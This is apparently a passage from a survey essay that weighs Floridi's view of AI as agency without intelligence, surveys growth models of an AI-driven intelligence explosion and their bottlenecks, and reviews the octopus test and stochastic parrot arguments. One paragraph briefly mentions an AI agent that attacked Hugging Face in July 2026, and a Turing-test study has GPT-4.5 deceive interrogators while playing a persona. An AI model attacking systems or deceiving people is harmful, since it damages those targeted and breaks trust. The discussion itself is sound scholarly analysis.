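Floridi also thinks the subject is an irresponsible distraction and a "rich-world preoccupation". He points out that some 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water in 2019. Simeone reads this as a defence of the victims of "slow violence" (the writer Rob Nixon's term for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight) against a more exciting story about sudden catastrophe. The figures are an excellent reason to spend more on water, but they are a reason to stop studying superintelligence only if that work takes money or attention away from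 water, and Floridi gives no evidence that it does.

In Floridi's account, AItheists overreact to the singularitarians. They argue that because a Turing machine cannot think, there is no genuine AI to cause problems, and people can enjoy the technology without worrying. Floridi agrees that computers cannot think and accepts nearly all of this argument, rejecting only the conclusion that there is nothing to discuss. He is right, because a machine that understands nothing can still change people's lives, as Verbeek's scanner does.

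It is harder to find anyone who holds the view Floridi attacks. He lists Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* among the AItheists' books, but Dreyfus warned in it that people might come to think of themselves as computers and become less intelligent as a result. Bishop, whose collection of essays on the Chinese room Floridi also cites, thinks machines without understanding may threaten human existence.

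### Successful action without a mind

Floridi argues that AI has separated successful action from intelligence. His favourite comparison is with a dishwasher, which can clean a plate without knowing what a plate is. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of his 2023 book on the ethics of AI, explains that the dishes come out the same as if washed by hand, although the process is completely different.

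Floridi argues that mindless machines can succeed at so much because people have rebuilt the machines' surroundings to suit them. In the *Financial Times* article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) gave the example of industrial robots. Carmakers construct a special environment around a robot in which it can hardly go wrong. Engineers call the space that a robot can work in its *envelope*, and Floridi calls the wider process of adapting surroundings to machines *enveloping* the world. Over several decades people have filled homes, roads and offices with sensors, databases and connected devices. A program can find the quickest way to the office without knowing what an office is, because people have already turned the streets and the traffic into data.

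Floridi also sees a danger in this. Churchill said that people shape their buildings and the buildings then shape them, and Floridi thinks the same applies to digital surroundings. If a city redesigned its streets for driverless cars, for example, its pedestrians would have to live with the result.

Enveloping is the most useful idea in Floridi's case because it leads to predictions. AI should do best where the work already consists of digital data and worst where somebody would first have to rebuild the surroundings. It has advanced much faster in programming and mathematics than in housework. In a passage that the education writer Downes quotes, Floridi also expected developers to make artificial training data by "ludifying" tasks, or turning them into something like games. Developers now train language models on mathematical problems and programming tasks that software can score, which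 is close to what he described.

But most AI research is digital too. Programs, training data and test results are already in a form machines can use, so enveloping gives little reason to think machines will be bad at designing better AI.

### The fourth revolution

In *The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2014) adds a step to Freud's list, which Mazlish had also used. People had already learned that they are not at the centre of the universe, the animal kingdom or their own minds. Since Turing, they have also lost their place at the centre of the *infosphere*, Floridi's word for the whole environment of information. They now share it with machines that handle much of that information better than they do. Floridi calls the book "moderately optimistic" and admits that every generation thinks it is special.

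Mazlish and Floridi describe the fourth step differently. Mazlish wanted people to accept that they are continuous with machines, as Darwin had shown they are with animals. Floridi thinks machines have no intelligence and that human intelligence "remains unique". On his account, machines now do many things better than people, but only people think, which makes his revolution much gentler than Darwin's.

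### Searle's review

Searle reviewed *The Fourth Revolution* together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in October 2014. According to Floridi, Searle accused him of believing in true AI and of thinking that reality is made of information. Floridi denied both charges in a letter to The New York Review of Books, calling the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He wrote that digital systems cannot think or know, and that he claimed only that people now understand the world in terms of information, as when they describe DNA as a code. The longer people live with digital technology, the less they separate life online from life offline, which he calls living "onlife". The magazine printed the word as "online", but it appears correctly in Floridi (2014), *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*, on his publisher's blog.

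In his answer, which appeared below the letter, Searle argued that a book or a thermometer contains information only because conscious beings can read it. Since information depends on minds and minds depend on brains, he concluded that information cannot be what the world is fundamentally made of. He quoted Floridi's statement that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real". Searle thought this was false as a claim about the world and trivial as a claim about people's conception of the world, since every such conception contains information.

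The book introduces that statement with the condition "once we interpret the latter [reality] informationally". This supports Floridi's milder reading, though the slogan suggests the stronger one. The milder reading is not trivial either, because it could matter a great deal if people now picture the world as data, much as people in the seventeenth century often pictured it as clockwork.

Searle also argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud described things that exist whatever anyone thinks of them, whereas information depends on minds. He added that he could find nothing like Floridi's views in Turing's work. He was probably right about Turing, but Floridi's argument only requires that Turing's machines changed people's idea of themselves, whether or not Turing said they would. It also doesn't matter much that information depends on minds, because money does too, as Searle had explained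 in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), and money has changed human life enormously.

Searle and Floridi disagree about whether machines act. Searle writes in his review that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). Floridi agrees that they have no intelligence but thinks they have agency, and his later work centres on this claim.

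### AI as a new kind of agent

A few months after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, Floridi (2023) called the abilities of such systems extraordinary in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. He asked ChatGPT to summarise *The Divine Comedy* and thought the result better than a mediocre student's. But when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it failed to answer "Laura". He concluded that language models work only on the form of a text and do not think, reason or understand.

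He thinks this kind of agency has no precedent. A wave can change a beach but cannot learn to change it differently. People had met successful, adaptable behaviour only in animals and other people, and had imagined it in gods and spirits, so they always took it as a sign of a mind. In a 2004 paper, Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders had proposed that an agent must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which it behaves. A trained language model meets the last condition rather loosely, because it can adapt within a conversation but its internal settings stay fixed.

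In 2025 Floridi published *La differenza fondamentale* ("The Fundamental Difference"). The Spanish edition (Floridi, 2026) is more bluntly titled *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence"). He also introduced the terms "Artificial Agency" and "Artificial Social Agency". *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) explains that these terms distinguish AI agents from animals, which act with purpose, from ordinary machines, which are deterministic, and from people, who have intentions. It uses the terms to study what might happen when many AI agents influence one another. This is a reasonable use of the idea, since a group of trading programs could rig a market even if none of them understood what a market was.

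Critics have attacked both halves of "agency without intelligence". Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, denies that language models lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents. She would keep the word "agent" for something closer to what philosophers of action mean by it. Wong (2025) objects that Floridi and many others assume that artificial systems can act and do not ask how. Noble and Noble, in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, reverse Floridi's view. They think intelligence can be artificial and find it even in books and databases, but hold that only living things can be responsible agents.

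Part of this dispute is about words. A chess program can be intelligent in whatever sense a book can, and Floridi would hardly deny that. But the words matter when something goes wrong, because people may be tempted to blame an "agent" instead of the company that released it. Floridi wants people to stay in charge, as "shepherds of AI systems".

### The aubergine bet and the Turing test

Floridi often used the Turing test as evidence that true AI was nowhere in sight. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass it within five years. Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. He invited Schmidt, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to take the bet and choose a food they disliked.

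No program won, so he did not have to eat the aubergine. The bet was even safer than he made it sound, because the gold medal required a program to handle pictures and sound as well as text. In 2022 Floridi wrote that the test was a "really, very low bar" and that no AI had ever passed it.

One did three years later, when GPT-4.5 passed in the study by Jones and Bergen. Their other results help to show what the machine had achieved:

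| System | Told to play a humanlike character? | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Each interrogator talked to one person and one machine at the same time, so guessing would give 50%. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the actual human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character, but only about a third of the time when it didn't. The instructions described a young person who knew internet slang, so the deception was partly the work of the people who wrote them.

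Floridi might blame the interrogators for this result rather than credit the machine. He had judged the Loebner competition and complained that other judges asked useless questions such as "do you like ice cream?" Many of Jones and Bergen's interrogators also relied on small talk. But the same people correctly identified Weizenbaum's ELIZA 77% of the time, so they had some ability to tell machines from humans.

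Floridi compared the Turing test to a driving test, in which anyone who fails is not a safe driver but someone who passes may still be unsafe. A machine passing the Turing test is therefore consistent with his theory, but it weakens his forecast. He treated repeated failure as evidence that true AI was not coming, so success must be at least some evidence against that forecast.

### Whether any performance could refute him

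Floridi said in 2022 that current and foreseeable AI has the intelligence of an abacus, "i.e., zero", and that adding more zeros will always give zero. He also said that anyone who defines thinking as doing tasks better by processing more data is having a "linguistic debate". If "zero intelligence" means zero understanding, no performance can refute his claim, because he would describe any success as more agency. On that reading, his position is as untestable as Searle's Chinese room argument and of as little use for predicting what machines will do next.

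Yet he used it to make forecasts. Floridi wrote in 2016 that a robot vacuum cleaner would clean better and better but would never book itself a holiday with his credit card. He also borrowed Dreyfus's comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon, and said existing technologies were not a step towards full AI. To show their limits, he cited a question from the 2015 Loebner Prize: if a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, what was too small? The best program did not answer it, replying instead that it was not a walking encyclopaedia.

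Language models now answer questions of that sort easily. They also book travel for people who ask them to, and one general-purpose model can write software, translate and prove theorems. This evidence counts against the point Floridi used the vacuum cleaner to make, that better performance at one task does not lead to ability at others. He could still correctly point out that no machine wants a holiday for itself, but that is a claim about desires rather than abilities.

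In 2023 Floridi wrote that language models are fragile, and that when they fail they fail suddenly and completely. This suggests a more testable version of his view. If the models lack understanding, they should keep failing this way whenever a problem is unlike anything in their training, however good they become at familiar ones. Floridi did not say which failures would have to disappear before he changed his mind. He also remarked that developers soon correct most such errors, which would make the question about Laura's mother a poor test a few months later.

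### Whether his advice survives

Floridi ends the 2022 article with five tasks. People should make AI good for the environment, use it to treat human beings as ends and never merely as means, make its stupidity work for human intelligence, use its predictive power to support freedom, and let it make them more human. He says the real problem is H.A.L., "humanity at large", not HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Apart from the phrase about stupidity, this advice would be equally sensible with or without superintelligence.

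His advice about what to ignore depends much more on the forecast. He tells readers not to lose sleep over superintelligence and not to engage with people who do. But he also criticises experts who say that dangerous machines are "not yet" possible and will not be for a long time. If that were true, he writes, "we should panic. Immediately." He therefore seems to agree with singularitarians that even a distant superintelligence would be alarming, and to disagree only about whether one will ever come.

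Floridi's theory of agency does little to rule out Good's loop. He expects mindless machines to outperform people at more and more tasks. Designing AI is a task, and the loop does not require understanding. Floridi would need a reason why machines will stay bad at this task in particular, or why their progress at it will soon level off. He offers the S-shaped curve, which shows that growth can stop but not when.

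A powerful agent can be dangerous without being intelligent. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to understand anything in Floridi's sense. If agents like this become much more capable, somebody will have to do the work on control that he dismissed as a distraction. Weizenbaum's question also becomes harder to avoid as computers improve. Their poor judgment was reason enough to keep them out of court, but once they judge well, his argument may be the main reason left.

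## Growth models of an intelligence explosion, 1960 to 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest for the time of Christ. The curve typically missed an estimate by about 7%, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They attributed this pattern of growth to a feedback loop in which people who can communicate cope with nature better the more of them there are, so a larger population grows at a faster rate. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

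The date has now passed. The table gives the curve and the real population in billions.

| Year | Curve | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

The forecast looked accurate for more than thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. But the curve required annual growth to rise from about 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, and the actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. The growth rate could have revealed that the feedback was failing decades before the total population fell behind the curve.

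*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to the model's lack of any limit on resources, but food did not run out. Technology kept improving, as von Foerster expected, and people had smaller families anyway, which broke the feedback loop between population and technology long before it reached a physical limit. The article also reports that a curve with its doomsday around 2100 fits reasonably well too, which suggests that the date was the least reliable part of the forecast.

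### The growth equation

Models of an intelligence explosion use von Foerster's growth equation with AI capability A in place of population: dA/dt = kA^r, where r is the feedback strength. In von Foerster's population curve, r is about 2.

Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r. The next doubling requires a gain twice as large, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last one. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. If r is 1.5, each takes 29% less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

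Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. Solving the equation gives A = (1 + t/2)² when r is 0.5, A = e^t when r is 1, and A = 1/(1 − t/2)² when r is 1.5.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With these starting values, growth becomes infinite after 1/(r − 1) years, which is ten years for r = 1.1 and a hundred for r = 1.01. With r = 1.01, A is about 7.5 after two years, almost the same as under exponential growth. Raising r slightly above the threshold of 1 therefore makes little practical difference for a long time.

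### Crowded research and harder ideas

The exponent r combines several effects that push in different directions. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones separated them in a model of technological progress:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If β is above 0 and the number of human researchers is fixed, the growth rate falls over time.

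AI changes this because its efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power C, and AI does all the research, then L = CA. Twice the efficiency means twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting CA into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and an explosion requires λ to exceed β. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies research output by 1.74, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 1.52, so the growth rate rises by about 15%. If β were 1 instead, the growth rate would fall by about 13%.

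Ord points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound, since they could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Many economists use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, which differs from the exponent, though both pass 1 at the same point. A clearer name for λ/β is the *returns ratio*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

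*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two copies. Ideas get harder to find, so each further doubling takes more papers. If the number triples each time, to six and then eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If it rises by only half each time, to three and then four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency reaches infinity at month eight.

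Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns ratio is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the current pace from software and hardware together. With a ratio of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series ends in under three months. These figures assume no crowding, which would reduce the difference between the two cases.

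The returns ratio determines whether growth explodes in this model, but not when. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from an earlier working paper. With these values, if efficiency initially doubles about every four and a half months, growth becomes infinite after about 17 months. Halving both λ and β leaves the ratio at 1.39 but delays the explosion to about 33 months. A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, whereas Jones assumed that λ was at most 1.

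### Solomonoff's example and the length of a round

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, modelled the feedback between AI and computer hardware decades before these economists. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. He argued that the cost would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, and that the halving time would keep shrinking as the number of artificial ones grew.

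His date depended on investment. If society spent enough each year to buy, at the initial price, the machine equivalent of a tenth of the human computer science community, growth would become infinite after about eleven years. Ten times as much spending would shorten this to about four and a half years, and a tenth as much would lengthen it to more than twenty-one. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted a hundredfold growth in the scientific community instead. He also thought a λ above 1 was plausible, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while human scientists communicate mostly in words.

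Ord's simpler version of Solomonoff's example gives the same series as Yudkowsky's 1996 illustration. Speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and so on, becoming infinite at year four.

If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a new model takes that long to train, the first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later one takes three months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs can currently take three months or more.

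| Year | A doubling every two years | Doubling time keeps halving | Three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

With the floor, growth is exponential and has no vertical asymptote, but it still runs at sixteenfold a year. That is about a millionfold over five years, so the lack of an asymptote would probably make little difference to people living through it.

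### Ord's theorem

The floor matters so much because AI improves in rounds, whereas dA/dt = kA^r treats improvement as continuous. If r = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 2, the continuous equation gives infinite capability after six months. If capability instead increases by A² once a year, it goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. It grows faster than any exponential but remains finite on every date.

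Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a singularity when each round takes a definite time:

1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from the rounds must add up without limit.

The theorem requires both conditions. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes, each with a first round that takes a year.

In one process, the first round takes a year, and later rounds take a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on. Each round multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years. There is never a singularity, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, though very slowly.

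In the other process, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to capability. Capability reaches about 10 after nearly nine years and about 226 after ninety, and becomes infinite soon after the hundredth year. Only this second, far gentler process has a singularity, so a mathematical singularity is a poor measure of how disruptive AI would be.

Growth can stay faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite on any date. Continuous equations allow this only in a narrow range of cases. One is dA/dt = A log A, which Kurzweil preferred in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. When Ord includes the length of each round, accelerating feedback normally produces this kind of growth. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, for example, would be faster than exponential but would not be a sign of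 an approaching singularity.

Ord doubts that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a language model in seconds, but this work is only a small part of AI research, and its gains would soon run out. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle into a very fast exponential, and eventually level off.

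Two other models support the point about time. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay before an improvement takes effect prevents a singularity in their equations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when research is very productive, the length of the development cycle limits how fast feedback builds up. It also finds that organisations sharing improvements can form an accelerating loop together even if none has one alone, which resembles what Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky.

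### Economic tests and bottlenecks

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for signs of an economic singularity in national statistics. Like Quiggin before him, he reasoned that the prospect of one depends heavily on how easily computing can replace other things. If it replaces them easily, productivity growth should accelerate and capital should take a rising share of income. Nordhaus tested for several such signs, found most of them missing, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

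His tests are good evidence that computers had not yet set off an explosion in the wider economy. They are weaker evidence about what comes next, because his data predate ChatGPT. A software explosion could also run for months inside one company before it affected a country's productivity figures.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained how rapid automation might not produce an explosion. If production needs many different tasks, the ones machines cannot do come to limit total output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) applies their model to AI research.

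The tenfold limit in Thorstad's example of a ten-step process assumes that the work needs every step in fixed proportions. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, the limit is much higher. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, AI that can do unlimited amounts of 90% of research tasks would speed up research by at most about 370 times.

That assumption comes from a general model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, not from observing AI laboratories. Hard-to-automate tasks could therefore be a severe or a fairly mild obstacle. They also matter less if AI keeps automating more of them. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even if AI never automates the last task, provided that the human share shrinks fast enough.

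### Estimates of the returns ratio

Economists estimate the returns ratio by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's central figures imply that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by that of the second gives a returns ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

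The efficiency figure combines four estimates. Tadepalli's main estimate tracks the fall in the computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, inferred from the prices of models that anyone can download. The other three concern training efficiency. The staff figure is based on headcounts at OpenAI and other AI laboratories.

Davidson has worked on several earlier estimates. One comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden published in 2025. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced two more in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also from 2025, and Ege Erdil and colleagues had made one from computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli collects the results:

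| Estimate | Central returns ratio | Range | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Efficiency of running and training AI models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Software doubling times in several fields |

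Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill think the data are weak and the models flawed, and they call for experiments.

Tadepalli's calculation also divides by staff growth alone, although laboratories' computing power grew enormously over the same period. If larger experiments produced part of the progress, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution, and the true returns ratio is lower. The figure also describes human researchers, so applying it to AI assumes that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

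A small change in the ratio makes a large difference to the forecast. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which they give as 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

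In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add feedback from the rest of the economy. Research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, so the result depends on those trends continuing. Ord's qualification also applies to the word "singularity", because a minimum time for each round would keep growth finite, though it could still be extremely fast.

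Tadepalli doubts that the returns ratio alone is enough. In Jones's model, enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher, which seems wrong for AI research. Tadepalli therefore requires AI to take on more kinds of research task as well as become more efficient at those it can already do. Greater efficiency alone leaves humans as the bottleneck, while new abilities alone spread the same computing power over more tasks without adding AI labour.

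Tadepalli estimates the growth of abilities from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and combines that part with the spread of lengths among 96 test tasks. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, well above the threshold, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

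Ord urges caution with this measure because the task length could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's test. Such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, both of which AI research needs.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible input values, and 49% of them produced an explosion. That figure depends on the ranges chosen, so Tadepalli does not treat it as a probability. The speed of efficiency gains matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the speed of efficiency gains differ by a factor of about ten.

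### The compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking more, for example about which experiments to run and how to design them.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, a growing number of AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits progress however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

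The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that if salaries rose by 10% relative to the price of computing, a company would use about 28% more computing per employee.

But an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts experiments near the size of the company's leading models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries because the models kept growing. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, effectively zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

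The same observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and both are weakly supported. Some salary figures come from job advertisements, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although the second estimate is supposed to show how companies vary that number.

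The underlying disagreement is over how well small experiments predict results in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and might learn to do it better. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed skill at extrapolation would not remove the bottleneck, because the number of useful experiments would still be limited. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of computing power for running AI researchers or training their successors could slow the loop.

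### How soon anyone could tell

Because the estimates are so close to the threshold, the loop's behaviour may be better evidence than any calculation made beforehand. Li and colleagues calculated how quickly an ideal observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. They assumed that this observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting pace and accepts a 5% chance of error.

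Using the same values that put the singularity at about 17 months, Li and colleagues found that the answer depends on the size of the improvements. If each one raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about six and a half months and leaves about ten before the singularity. If each one doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two. They offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

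People outside the laboratories would have less warning than that, because they see only the finished models, not the improvements that go into them. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

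## Deflationary arguments about language models, 2020 to 2026

Growth models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI can take over research from people. Since 2020, several writers have argued that language models, the most successful kind of AI in those years, cannot do this because of how they learn.

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers show it part of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make what actually came next more likely. After trillions of words of this training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further, for example on answers that people have rated and on problems whose solutions software can check.

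### The octopus test

Two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that predicting text cannot teach a machine what the text means ("NLU" is natural language understanding). Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, above all to what a speaker wants to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only *form*, such as marks on a page.
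3. Form alone does not hold enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

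The octopus manages small talk easily. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail at this point, because it cannot connect the words to real sticks or bears. They put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

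Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers. Bender and Koller instead predict that a machine with no grasp of meaning will eventually make mistakes that reveal this, so evidence can count against their position.

The third premise is the most doubtful. The octopus overhears only two people, whereas a language model is trained on encyclopaedias, repair manuals and advice about bears, which describe in detail how things relate to one another. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have something new to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner that picks up general rules doesn't need to memorise every reply, just as a child who has learned to add can do sums that nobody has set before.

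Bender and Koller's example from programming shows the same difficulty. They imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, with no information about what any program does when it runs, and think it absurd to expect the model to run one. Colleagues pointed out that the programs on GitHub include tests, which state the correct output for a given input. They agreed that a model equipped to interpret these tests could conceivably learn what Java means. Ordinary writing is similar in that it often describes a situation and then what somebody did about it.

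The second premise is out of date. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn only by predicting text, and accepted that a model might learn some meaning from photographs or human-labelled exercises. Developers now train the leading models on images, human ratings and the results of running code.

Bender and Koller also considered a model that learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any example translations. They wrote that if such a model became accurate enough, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, though it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who concludes from every new success that the task did not require understanding can never be refuted, but also can't name any task that machines will be unable to do.

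### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its best-known slogan. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, interprets the phrase as comparing language models with *n-gram models*, an older technique that predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the last few. An n-gram model that uses only the last five digits cannot add two ten-digit numbers, because it cannot use most of the digits. A modern language model does not share this limit, because it can use an entire long text at once.

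Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about harm rather than ability. UW News, the news service of Bender's university, summarised these harms as perpetuating racism and causing significant environmental damage. Bender, Gebru and colleagues advised developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, and to choose and document their data carefully instead of "ingesting everything on the web". This advice does not depend on whether language models are stochastic parrots, because a model that could prove theorems would still use electricity and repeat the prejudices in its training data.

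### Larson on guessing explanations

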